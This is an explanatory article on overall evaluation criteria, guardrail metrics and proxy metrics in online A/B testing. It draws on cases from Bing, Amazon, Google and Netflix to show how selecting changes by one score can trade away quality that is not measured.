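# Overall evaluation criteria and guardrail metrics: how well they keep selection from trading away unmeasured quality

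## What overall evaluation criteria and guardrail metrics are

An overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the measure of success a company agrees to use to judge proposed changes to its product. It usually combines several quantities, and its designers want a week or two of OEC data to predict value over years. A guardrail metric is a quantity that a change need not improve but must not worsen beyond a set amount. Web companies use both to decide which changes to release to all their users.

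### From test to launch

The metrics come from A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns each user to the current product or to a changed version, called a variant. Each user keeps the same version throughout. Software logs what the users do, and analysts turn the logs into metrics such as clicks per user, revenue per user or the seconds a page takes to load. Holidays, news and competitors' moves affect both groups alike, so if the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the change is the likely cause. The decision to give the variant to everyone is called the launch.

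Amazon ran such a test on a credit-card offer it had placed on its home page in 2004. The team moved the offer to the shopping-cart page, where shoppers have already shown they intend to buy, and added a calculation of the savings. The move raised annual profit by tens of millions of dollars, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the standard textbook on the subject, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu. Such wins are rare. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they targeted, and the chapter reports a success rate nearer 10 to 20 percent on some measures in products that engineers have tuned for years.

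Companies can also gather evidence before and after the test. An offline metric is a score that engineers compute on logged data before any user sees the variant. Computing it takes little effort and lets them discard weak candidates early. A holdout group is a set of users whom the company keeps on the old product for months to measure the combined effect of many launches.

The obvious way to choose among several tested variants is one-number selection, which means launching whichever variant scores highest on a single metric. This can pick the wrong variant because the score is noisy or because the metric leaves out part of what matters, and reducing the noise doesn't fix that second problem.

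### Noise: the optimizer's curse

Every measured change is the true change plus some error, because the users in one group differ a little by chance from those in the other. A variant can rank first because it is good or because chance raised its result, and picking the top-ranked variant favours those that chance helped. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that a decision-maker who takes the highest estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

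*Optimizer's curse*, a forum entry, reproduces their example of three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one, so the highest of the three averages 0.85. If a test measures clicks with a standard error of half a percent, the best of three worthless variants will on average appear to add about 0.4 percent. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, averaging about 2.0 standard deviations for the best of 30 worthless options and about 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

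How much this matters depends on how the company uses the estimate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the winner's inflated estimate from regret, which is the value lost by launching something other than the best variant. Suppose two variants truly add 1.0 and 0.8 percent, but the test measures them as 0.9 and 1.3. The company launches the weaker one, expecting 1.3, and gets 0.8. The estimate was too high by 0.5, but the regret is only 0.2. In the paper's simulations, choosing the top scorer was the best way to keep regret low whenever the variants differed, while correcting the estimates helped forecast what the winner would deliver. Noise alone is therefore a weaker objection to picking the top scorer than it first appears, at least when the metric is the right one. However, a variant that won by luck brings no real gain to offset any harm it does elsewhere.

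One defence is to test each successful idea again and credit the team only with the second result, as the relevance team at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, does. Another, which needs no second test, is to shrink the estimates. The basic version multiplies the measured effect by τ/(τ + σ²), where τ is the variance of true effects across past experiments and σ² is the squared standard error of the test. When the two are equal, the estimate is halved.

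Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a refinement at Meta that barely changes estimates of very large effects. They compared how well each method predicted the results of 167 experiments when Meta repeated them on new samples. The raw estimates missed by 0.128 percentage points on average, the basic version by 0.112 and the refinement by 0.101. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the repeats. The refinement's error was about a fifth lower than that of the raw estimates, which is useful, but it only helps the company measure its chosen metric more accurately.

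### Omission: Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later put the point in its familiar general form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates this in a discussion of AI benchmarks.

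Suppose a company uses a metric M to decide which product variants to launch. It picked M because, in past data, M rose together with V, the value the company actually cares about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the choice with the highest expected M need not have the highest expected V. The correlation described the product as it was, but each new variant changes the product, and some variants raise M without raising V, or while lowering it.

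*Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* (Microsoft Research, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news site that replaced the Outlook button on the home page with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 percent because users were confused and were clicking repeatedly. The team discovered this when it split the result by date and saw clicks falling quickly from day to day. Testing ten times as many users would have measured the increase more precisely, but it would not have shown that the increase came from confusion.

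*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that optimizing a proxy harder does not always reduce the target, and that the outcome depends on the measure, the environment and the available choices. The available choices matter here because a metric that worked well when a team tried thirty cautious ideas a year may not work when something proposes thousands of odd ones.

### The composite and the veto

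An OEC addresses omission by including more of V in the score. It is usually a weighted sum of the percentage change in each quantity, and the weights set how much of one quantity the company will trade for another. If return visits carry three times the weight of clicks, the company will accept a one percent loss of return visits for any gain in clicks above three percent. Kohavi and his co-authors recommend a single criterion because somebody has to make these trades anyway, and a formula makes everyone use the same terms. Bing, for instance, weighs revenue against measures of user experience.

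A guardrail works by exclusion. The variant must still improve some success metric, a metric on which improvement is a condition of launch. Spotify's *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives an example in which the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts, so that music cannot grow by eating podcast listening. The largest loss the company will accept on a guardrail is its tolerance, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) writes the rule compactly. With G the change in guardrail k and τ its tolerance (a different τ from the variance above), a variant stays in contention only if

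G_k ≥ −τ_k for every guardrail k.

The word "every" makes this a veto, so one failure blocks the launch, whatever the gains elsewhere. Some companies instead escalate a launch that fails a guardrail to people for review.

Guardrails usually allow some loss. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a Microsoft paper on misread metrics, notes that almost any new feature makes a page load slightly slower, so teams expect small losses on load time and generally forbid large ones. The paper also shows that a guardrail can raise a false alarm. In one test on the MSN home page, links opened in a new browser tab and average load time rose by 8.32 percent, though the page had not become slower. Readers no longer pressed the back button, so the quick reloads it used to trigger dropped out of the average.

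Other guardrails check that the test itself is working. The most common one checks whether the two groups have the sizes that random assignment should produce. If they do not, the test is faulty and its results cannot be trusted.

*Introduction and Motivation* treats a composite and a veto as equivalent. The chapter argues that on a sinking cruise ship, passenger safety deserves so much weight in any criterion that nobody would trade it away, and that one can "equivalently" make it a guardrail. The equivalence is only approximate. With any finite weight, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a loss in safety. A heavy weight also raises a variant's score for improving safety, which a guardrail does not do.

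*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), on how review boards should govern guardrails, recommends strict blocking for non-negotiable measures such as server errors. As an alternative, it offers a weighted sum of expected losses where a board is willing to set exchange rates between metrics. A guardrail can also be a composite. One in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* combines clicks plus ten times conversions into a single score, which must keep at least 97 percent of its former value.

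### Three variants, three rules

Suppose a company runs a service that answers questions, and tests three variants with these results.

| Variant | Clicks | Return visits | Clicks + 3 × return visits | Guardrail: return visits no worse than −0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0% | −1.0% | −1.0 | fails |
| B | +1.2% | −0.1% | +0.9 | passes |
| C | +0.5% | +0.2% | +1.1 | passes |

If the company chooses by clicks alone, it launches A, which also drives the most people away. If it chooses by the composite, it launches C. If it chooses the version with the most clicks among those that pass the guardrail, it launches B, because A fails the guardrail and B gets more clicks than C.

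The composite's choice depends heavily on the weight given to return visits. A wins again if the weight is below about 0.9, B wins if it is between about 0.9 and 2.3, and C wins if it is higher. The company has to get the right weight from outside the test, usually from evidence on how much a returning user is worth. The guardrail has the same weakness, because tightening its tolerance from 0.2 to zero changes the choice from B to C.

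The rules also differ on extreme results. If A had raised clicks by 4.5 percent with the same loss of return visits, its composite score of +1.5 would be the highest, but the guardrail would still reject it. A guardrail is therefore safer against a variant with a very large gain on one metric, which is the kind of variant a wide search turns up. This holds only if the measured loss is close to the true one. B's measured change of −0.1 might hide a true change of −0.3, and companies such as Airbnb and Spotify have built statistical rules for that problem.

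The table doesn't show that variant B words its answers more confidently and gets more of them wrong. Users click more, and two weeks is too short for most of them to discover the errors and leave. Factual accuracy is an unmeasured quality here, meaning that users value it but no metric in the set records it. The guardrail protected return visits, but the company still launched B, which misinforms people. The composite did not select B, but only by luck, since B would have won with a weight of 2. A guardrail on accuracy would have caught the fault if someone had thought of accuracy beforehand and found a way to score it during the test.

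### Where the practice came from

The term "overall evaluation criterion" comes from the design of experiments, the branch of statistics concerned with planning trials. *Introduction and Motivation* cites a 2001 text by Roy for the advice to combine several objectives into one weighted measure. Kohavi applied the idea to software at Microsoft, where he led the group that built the company's experimentation system. In a slide deck, Kohavi (2008) stresses that the value of ideas is hard to judge without data and that an organization must agree on what it is optimizing. By 2017 most Microsoft teams computed hundreds of metrics for each experiment but used only a handful to decide whether to launch.

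Practitioners now usually cite the requirements that Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) set out in their textbook, in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*. Metrics should be measurable within the length of an experiment and sensitive enough to register a difference. The criterion they form should also drive long-term objectives, or the organization should at least have reason to believe that it does.

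These demands conflict. Profit is easy to measure in two weeks, but Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) point out in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* that a company can increase it by raising prices and lose customers later. They consider repeat visits a much better criterion for a search engine. However, repeat visits are hard to change, and detecting a change takes more users than detecting one of the same size in other metrics. Running a test longer also adds statistical power for click-through rate but not for sessions per user. Teams that must show results within two weeks therefore have a constant reason to prefer clicks.

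## Bing: the bug that raised queries and revenue

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave one group of users very poor search results. Yet the two measures the business used to track its progress both improved, with distinct queries per user rising by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Ron Kohavi and five Microsoft colleagues reported the case in the 2012 paper *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*.

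The bad results caused both increases. Users who did not find what they wanted rephrased their queries and searched again. The ads looked more relevant next to the poor results, so users clicked them more often.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for changes this large. Bing (2013) noted on its blog that experiments quite often move revenue by 1 percent unintentionally, and the bug raised it by 30 percent. A larger test would not have caught the bug. Because queries and revenue both rose, neither a composite of the two nor a guardrail on either one would have caught it.

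An alarm for implausibly large gains, like the one Bing has, helps, but large gains are sometimes real. The textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* describes a new layout for ad titles that set off Bing's revenue alarm within hours. The layout raised revenue by 12 percent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting key measures of user experience. The gain held up when Bing repeated the test. Staff who investigate an alarm still need some measure of user experience to tell a good ad layout from a broken search engine.

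### Splitting up the query count

Bing's executives had two long-term goals, revenue per search and query share, and many projects had incentives to raise them. Query share is the number of distinct queries on Bing in a month divided by the number on all search engines. (If a user repeats a query within half an hour, it counts once.) Bing can easily count its own queries, so Kohavi and his colleagues split that count into three factors:

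distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

An experiment can't show an effect on users per month, because the company decides how many users go into each group. Queries per session can rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up. Ideally Bing would minimize queries per task, provided users still complete the task, but tasks are hard to identify in a log. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise when people are satisfied and come back.

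Total queries can rise even when search gets worse for users. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 users each make 10 visits a month and enter 2 queries per visit, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug then raises queries per visit to 2.2 and lowers visits per user to 9.7. The total rises 6.7 percent to 21,340, although people are searching harder and returning less often. Visits per user would have to drop below about 9.1 before the total fell.

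Bing made sessions per user a key component of its overall evaluation criterion. Kohavi and his colleagues advised raising revenue only when doing so did not hurt measures such as sessions per user, which in effect makes sessions per user a guardrail on revenue.

The 2012 paper does not report what happened to sessions per user during the bug, so this case alone does not prove that the new criterion would have caught it. Other evidence suggests it would have, given enough time. In a separate 2013 experiment, Bing made its results worse on purpose. Users put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms. Most tests last two weeks or less, so they may end before such a gradual decline shows.

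### What the choice cost

The price was sensitivity, since even a longer test does not make a change in sessions per user easier to detect. The reason lies in the width of the confidence interval around the measured percentage change, which is roughly proportional to

CV / √n

where n is the number of users and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean. For most metrics CV stays about the same as a test goes on, so the interval narrows as more users arrive. With sessions per user, the standard deviation grew faster than the mean, and CV rose almost as fast as √n. Over 31 days the ratio changed by less than 10 percent. Bing can get a more precise answer only by putting more users into the test each day, which leaves fewer for other tests.

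There is also a behavioural reason. Dmitriev and Wu (2016) argue in *Measuring Metrics* that if a person's need for web search is constant, extra sessions on Bing have to come from a rival engine. Few people change their habits that much during a short test.

So a test that finds no significant change in sessions per user gives little reassurance. The variant may be harmless, or it may be driving people away too slowly for the test to detect. Bing could get a more sensitive metric by dividing one count by another, which usually reduces the variance. Dividing queries by sessions gives a more sensitive metric than queries per user, but queries per session also rises when search gets worse.

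### Four classes of metric

Microsoft's teams look at the criterion alongside many other metrics. Dmitriev and colleagues sort these into four classes by their role in the decision.

| Class | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Did the test run properly? | Ratio of users in the two groups |
| OEC | Did the variant succeed? | Sessions per user, at Bing |
| Guardrail | Did it do harm the team will not accept? | Page load time |
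| Local and diagnostic | Which part of the product changed, and why? | Click-through rate of one item on a page |

Local metrics are easy to misread. When the MSN team moved a block of links from near the bottom of the home page to a higher position, the block's click-through rate fell by 40 percent because the number of times users saw it rose by 200 percent, while clicks on it rose by 74 percent. The click-through rate of the whole page stayed flat, revenue rose, and the analysts judged the change a good one.

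The same metric can be a goal or a diagnostic, depending on how a company uses it. Bing's managers had treated queries as a goal. If they had treated them as a diagnostic, a 10 percent jump in queries per user would have been a reason to look at the results page.

### Testing metrics on past experiments

Bing later built a system for checking whether a proposed metric was suitable for any of these roles. It recomputes the metric on a set of past experiments and compares the results with what people have since concluded about each experiment.

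Dmitriev and Wu describe two main corpora. The first is a random sample of recent experiments, filtered to remove tests that were set up wrongly or had too few users to show anything. Analysts assembled the second corpus of more than 100 experiments by hand. They chose representative tests from different parts of the product, tests that Bing had run purely to learn about users, and tests with known bugs that had hurt users. They also looked for cases where the existing metrics gave the wrong answer.

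Each experiment in the second corpus is labelled positive or negative, according to whether the change was good for users. To decide the label, the experiment's owner and a panel of analysts review user studies, feedback and any other data they can find. They don't just go by whether the change launched, because Bing sometimes launches a change as a step towards something else and sometimes shelves an early version of a good idea. Dmitriev and Wu call the process slow and expensive, and say the choice of experiments is inherently biased. They advise analysts to check any conclusion on the random sample as well.

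The system scores a metric on two properties. Sensitivity is how readily the metric responds to the changes the company actually makes. In its simpler form, it is the share of experiments in which the metric moved by a statistically significant amount. Alignment is whether the metric moves in the direction of the label:

label agreement = max(N₊, N₋) / N

N is the number of labelled experiments. N₊ is the number in which the metric moved significantly in the same direction as the label, and N₋ is the number in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction. The formula uses the larger of the two because lower is better for some metrics, such as load time.

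Suppose a metric moves significantly in 30 of 100 experiments, matching the label in 24 and contradicting it in 6. Its sensitivity is 0.30 and its agreement is 0.24. A metric that never contradicted the label but moved in only five experiments would score 0.05 on both. Sessions per user had the lowest agreement of the common search metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, despite the good argument for it, because it so rarely moved significantly. The click rate on web results did best among the simple metrics. Queries per user and the click rate on ads agreed with the labels better when a rise was counted as bad, so a rise in either usually meant that users were worse off, as it had during the bug.

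One application concerned the effort users spend finding an answer. A common measure is Time to Click, the time from the first query of a session to the first click on a result. But a user may click on a useless page and come straight back. Time to Long Click instead measures the time to the first click after which the user stays away from Bing for at least 30 seconds. Whether this would be better was not obvious beforehand, because some sessions have no long click and so provide no data.

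On the labelled corpus, switching to long clicks, a small change in definition, almost doubled sensitivity and tripled label agreement, while the number of disagreements stayed the same. Where the two metrics moved significantly in opposite directions, Time to Long Click matched the label. The method's main attraction is that Bing could settle a question about metrics with evidence it already had.

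### Learning the weights

Bing's analysts proposed a metric and then tested it. Researchers at Google went further by using past experiments to choose the weights of a composite metric. They start with a north star, the long-term outcome that a company wants to improve but can't measure well in a short test. They then look for a proxy for it, made by combining faster metrics.

In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) used more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, with daily active users as the north star. They compared 70 candidate metrics and found that the more sensitive ones tended to be less correlated with the long-term outcome. Daily active users measured early in the test was the most correlated and the least sensitive. Their method divides the range of sensitivity into bands and searches each band for the weights that give the highest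 correlation. The team then picks one of the resulting proxies, none of which can be made more sensitive without losing correlation.

They then checked the chosen proxy on more than 500 related experiments from the next six months. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. The proxy detected 72 percent of the experiments with a significant long-term effect, while the short-term north star detected about 40 percent. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in this set, and the researchers put the rate at under 1 percent in their other analyses. Testing a proxy on later experiments gives much better evidence than showing that it fits the experiments used to set its weights.

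Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two properties in a single formula:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the north star. Noise is the sampling variance of the proxy in the new test, and signal is the variance of its true effects across past tests. Noise shrinks as a test grows, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

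For example, suppose proxy A has a correlation of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, and proxy B has a correlation of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.44. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.50, so the company should use B. With ten times as many users, the ratios fall to 0.8 and 0.044. A then scores 0.67 and B scores 0.59, so the company should switch to A.

Estimating r is hard because chance can put slightly more active users in one group, which makes both the proxy and the north star look better there, whatever the variant did. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that this shared noise had a correlation of about 0.6 for many of their proxies, so a simple comparison across experiments can overstate how well a proxy aligns with the north star. They used a statistical model to separate the noise from the true effects. On 307 tests from a recommendation system, their composite reached a quality of 0.302 on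 held-out data, a modest improvement over 0.279 for an earlier method.

The newest development of this approach comes from Netflix. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) considers tests where the company can measure the north star, but too noisily to rely on it. It proposes deciding these tests by a weighted average of the north star and a proxy. In a programme of 15 tests at Netflix, the proxy was clicks and the north star was plays. At the median size of about 5 million users per group, the best blend put 52 percent of the weight on clicks. Below about 2 million users per group, it used clicks alone, and at 25 million it put roughly 90 percent of the weight on plays.

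Chou's simulations also show that when a variant has no effect on the north star, a company that looks only at the proxy is more likely to launch it as the test gets larger, unless the two metrics are perfectly aligned. A larger test detects the variant's effect on the proxy more reliably, and that effect misleads the company.

The mathematics implies that the best weight on the proxy rises when tests are smaller and when the company sets a stricter significance threshold for launching. Having many candidates pushes a company towards both, because it has fewer users for each test and needs to screen out candidates that win by luck. Each step is reasonable, but together they make the launch decision depend more on the proxy, which is easier to move and less closely tied to what the company wants.

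### Changes of a kind nobody has tried

These methods assume that future experiments will resemble past ones, or more precisely, that the true effects of all the experiments are independent draws from one distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this assumption strong and unsuitable for some applications, though they found no significant evidence against it when they tested their data. Zito and colleagues think it is reasonable when teams keep making small adjustments to the same recommendation algorithm.

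Even in familiar settings, early data can be less reliable for launch decisions than its overall accuracy suggests. *PROXIMA* (2026), which presents a method for auditing proxies, cites a check at Netflix covering 200 tests. Predictions from 14 days of data were 95 percent consistent with the outcomes at 63 days. But precision for launch decisions, which matters more to a company looking for winners, was 79 percent, so the later data did not support about a fifth of the launches based on the early data. Much of the gap is probably because many tests end without a launch under either measure.

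A proxy may have no track record on unfamiliar kinds of change. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe generally agreed that a proxy works well only among experiments of the same class, and that one learned from notification experiments could badly mislead a team working on ranking. One participant gave an example. Suppose that in past experiments, engagement on day 7 predicted engagement on day 60, and a team then starts sending users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises because the notification arrives that day, so it no longer predicts engagement on day 60. The proxy would fail on this change even if every past experiment were sound and correctly labelled.

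The corpus also has few extreme results among the tests it does cover. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, so long experiments tend to be those with moderate effects. Obvious failures are especially scarce. Bing's random sample has a similar gap, because its filters discard results that look implausible, such as doubled revenue. A wide search for the highest score is likely to turn up extreme results, for which the company has the least evidence.

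Bing's preferred version of label agreement adds to the problem. It counts the experiments where a metric matched the label and ignores those where it didn't, on the grounds that analysts usually know the reason for a disagreement and other metrics give a warning. This is sensible when people propose changes for ordinary reasons and disagreements are occasional. But if a metric is right on 40 experiments and wrong on 5, there are five known ways for a bad change to score well, and a process that selects for high scores will favour more changes like those.

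One workshop participant disagreed with the majority and thought that broad measures, such as an OEC, could carry over from one class to another. This view has some merit, because the case for sessions per user rests partly on the idea that satisfied people come back, which should hold for kinds of change that the corpus does not contain. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling the two views by comparing experiments that affect users through the same mechanism. By that standard, sessions per user is a fair test of better search results but a poor test of reminder emails, which can bring people back without satisfying them.

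### What refreshing the corpus takes

A company can address much of this by adding new experiments to the corpus. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* reports refitting its proxy every five to six months and recommends a cumulative holdout group that receives none of the launches approved using the proxy. If the proxy has led to good launch decisions, the north star should be higher among users who received the launches than in the holdout group.

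This is a good check on the whole programme, but it is slow and does not show which launch caused the damage. To correct the weights, a company needs long-run results for individual changes. According to Sigerson and colleagues, learning a proxy from experiments alone takes at least as many long-run experiments as the proxy has components, and many organizations have too few relevant ones. They add that even a few long experiments are valuable for checking an existing proxy.

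The new experiments also have to include variants that scored badly on the proxy. If a company follows up only the variants that scored well, it can discover that some of them were bad, but not that some of the rejected ones were good. So it has to keep some rejected variants running on real users for months. Deliberately degrading the product, as Bing did in its 2013 experiment, is another source of evidence, and it too gives some people a worse product. For a corpus like Bing's, the panel must then review every addition. Sigerson and colleagues cite a figure of about 100,000 tests a year for Microsoft as a whole, and no panel could label more than a small sample of those.

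Refreshing the proxy always lags behind new kinds of change. If a new kind first appears just after a refit, the company may judge it by the old weights for another five or six months. A team that tries 30 ideas a year will make about 15 decisions in that time, while a team whose AI agents propose changes could make thousands. The company could run longer tests on unfamiliar changes and keep the proxy for routine ones, but somebody would have to recognize which changes are unfamiliar. A variant that exploits the proxy in a new way can look like any other variant with a good score.

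## Amazon and Google: charging the criterion for delayed harm

Before it runs a test, a company sometimes knows how a change is likely to do harm. People who get too much e-mail unsubscribe, and people who see too many poor ads stop looking at ads. Amazon and Google each estimated what such a harm would later cost them and subtracted that from the short-term gains they measured.

### The price of an unsubscribe

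Amazon ran automated e-mail campaigns, such as messages telling customers about a new book by an author they had bought before. It first judged each campaign by the revenue from clicks on its messages. Kohavi and colleagues, who describe the case in their textbook, point out that this measure rewards sending more mail, because an extra message can raise the measured revenue but never lower it.

Customers began to complain, so Amazon limited how often it would e-mail any one person. That left it to decide which campaign should get the next slot, and the limit was the same for customers who liked the messages as for those who didn't. Amazon then changed the criterion itself:

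OEC = (R − s × L) / n

R is the revenue from clicks on the campaign's messages, s is the number of users who unsubscribe, L is the lifetime value lost with each unsubscribe, and n is the number of users in the variant. Kohavi, a former director of data mining and personalization at Amazon, explained in an interview excerpted in Refound's *Ronny Kohavi* that an unsubscribe has a cost because the company can no longer e-mail that user. His team studied the size of that loss separately.

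In an invented example, a daily-deals campaign goes to 100,000 people, earns $10,000 and causes 2,200 of them to unsubscribe. By the old measure, it gains 10 cents per user. If each unsubscribe costs $5, the unsubscribes cost $11,000 in total and the campaign loses 1 cent per user.

When Amazon applied the new criterion, more than half of its automated campaigns turned negative, even though it had set L at only a few dollars. A higher L could only have turned more of them negative, so the finding that many campaigns did harm did not depend on a high estimate of L.

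Putting a price on unsubscribes also gave Amazon a reason to make each one less costly. It redesigned the unsubscribe page so that, by default, people left only one family of campaigns instead of the whole list.

However, the formula includes a cost only for people who unsubscribe. It includes none for customers who delete every message unread, or for those who stay on the list but shop at Amazon less because the emails irritate them.

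### Measuring how users learn to ignore ads

Google's problem was harder because logs don't record when someone stops looking at ads. "Displaying more ads is a trivial way to raise revenue," Kohavi said in Lenny's Podcast's *The ultimate guide to A/B testing* (2023), adding that it hurts the user experience. *Focus on the Long-term* (glinden, 2022) explains that a search engine that shows more ads has to use worse ones. Revenue rises at once, but over time people look at ads less, click on them less and become less likely to return.

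In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied this effect on Google's search page. They call it "blindness" when users become less inclined to click on ads and "sightedness" when they become more inclined.

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer does not isolate the learned effect. Showing more ads also changes the number of clicks immediately, and this immediate effect drifts with the season and with other updates to the system. The learned effect is often much smaller, so even a little drift can hide it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), a blog post by the three researchers, describes their solution.

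They first give one group the changed ads for several months while a control group keeps the old ones. Then they show both groups the same ads. Since the two groups now get identical treatment, any remaining difference must come from what users learned earlier:

learned effect = (click rate of the exposed group − click rate of the control group) / click rate of the control group

Suppose the control group now clicks on 4.00 percent of ads and the exposed group on 3.88 percent. The months of extra ads have made users 3 percent less likely to click.

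This method gives no result until the treatment ends. To follow the learning as it happens, the researchers added a second group that also sees the changed ads, but they draw its members afresh each day from a large pool of users who normally see the old ones. On any given day both groups see the changed ads, and only the first has had time to adapt to them. (Google actually assigned browser cookies to the groups, so a person who cleared their cookies counted as a new user.)

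Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to ad load and ranking this way. In each case the learned effect approached a new level along roughly the same kind of curve:

effect after t days = final effect × (1 − e^(−kt))

All ten had the same learning rate, k. If half the learning took a hypothetical 30 days, a two-week test would capture only about 28 percent of the final effect.

### From a measurement to a criterion

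Each of these studies took about three months, too long for everyday launch decisions, so the researchers built models that predict the learned effect from measures available in a short test. As with the learned proxies described earlier, they took the weights from past experiments. The predictions depended mainly on the quality of the ads that users had seen or clicked, judged by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to.

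Google used these predictions in a long-term OEC. In a simple case, advertisers pay by the click and the number of searches stays the same. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 2 percent in a short test, but the model predicts that the click rate will fall by 3 percent once users have adapted. Long-term revenue would then be 1.02 × 0.97 ≈ 0.989 times its former level, a loss of about 1 percent.

Each data point was a three-month study, so the researchers had very few, and several came from similar changes. They warn that with such data, the usual check of fitting a model on one part and testing it on the rest can overstate the model's accuracy. They chose simple models whose terms they could interpret. The models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ad system, but changes to the page's appearance were much harder to model.

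The models' success also suggests that the measured effect does not come merely from which cookies survive. Cookies that last for months may belong to unusual users, which could in principle create a false effect, but it is hard to see why ad quality would predict that error.

### What Google changed

In 2011 Google changed the function that ranks ads in its auction to include the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. Hohnhold and colleagues also found strong learned effects on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. The cut reduced revenue at first, but they report that it was eventually good for both users and the business.

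In internal slides that later became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case, Google (2023) gives a compact version of the rule:

long-term value of an ad = bid × predicted click rate − β

The first term is the payment Google expects from showing the ad, and β is the "blindness" cost. Suppose β is 4 cents. An ad with a bid of $2.00 and a click rate of 3 percent has an expected payment of 6 cents and a long-term value of 2 cents. An ad with a bid of $6.00 and a click rate of 0.5 percent has an expected payment of 3 cents, so showing it loses a cent even if the space would otherwise stay empty.

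The slides describe a set of changes, called Melting Pot, that raised these charges and greatly reduced the number of ads. Revenue per thousand searches or page views, the usual measure, fell sharply at first but recovered after several weeks. Total revenue recovered after several months. An ordinary two-week test would have shown the loss but probably not the recovery.

According to the slides, β also acts as a pricing mechanism, because advertisers pay more when it is higher, and Google cannot separate this effect from β's role in protecting users. The recovery in revenue is therefore weaker evidence about user learning than the test that shows both groups the same ads. Advertisers may also have changed their bids over those months. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that experiments that randomize users are not suited to measuring effects on advertisers, so Google's criterion could account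 for harm to users but leave out what a higher β costs advertisers.

### When the price is wrong

Both companies had identified the harm in advance, could observe it through unsubscribes at Amazon and learned click rates at Google, and could estimate its cost in revenue. A score such as Facebook's, which adds up different kinds of engagement, has no common unit like revenue. But even an estimate in dollars can be wrong, and the choice of campaign can depend on it.

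The next table extends the invented e-mail example to three campaigns, each sent to 100,000 people. The last three columns show the criterion in cents per user at different values of L.

| Campaign | Revenue | Unsubscribes | L = $2.50 | L = $5 | L = $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily deals | $10,000 | 2,200 | **4.50** | −1.00 | −12.00 |
| New book by a favourite author | $5,000 | 300 | 4.25 | **3.50** | 2.00 |
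| Reminder to buy printer ink | $3,000 | 50 | 2.88 | 2.75 | **2.50** |

At a price of $5 the company chooses the book campaign, at $2.50 it chooses daily deals, and at $10 it chooses the ink reminder. If the true cost is $5, the book campaign gains $3,500, daily deals lose $1,000, and the ink reminder gains $2,750. Using $2.50 therefore costs the company $4,500, while using $10 costs it only $750. In this example, at least, it is much safer to set the price too high.

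An error of this size is realistic. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, report an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, a music-streaming service. They assigned listeners to nine groups with different numbers of ads, the highest more than twice the lowest, and kept the groups fixed for 21 months. People who heard more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to still be listening in the final month. Sensitivity to ads was three times what a month-long experiment would have shown. A company that used one month of data to set the penalty for ads in its criterion would have set it at about a third of the right amount.

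However, another company can't simply multiply its own short-term estimate by three. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) found that the long-term effect of ads was much smaller than the short-term effect over the first three months. The study varied the number of ads but kept their quality constant, which may explain part of the difference from Google, where quality drove the learning. Three months may also have been too short.

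The cost of an unsubscribe is uncertain for a different reason. People who unsubscribe probably bought less through e-mail than those who stay, so the average revenue per subscriber would overstate the company's loss. If they also shop less because the messages annoyed them, counting only lost e-mail revenue would understate the loss.

Searching through more candidates makes a low price more damaging. If the company uses an estimate L′ and the true cost is L, then

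true value per user = score − (L − L′) × s / n

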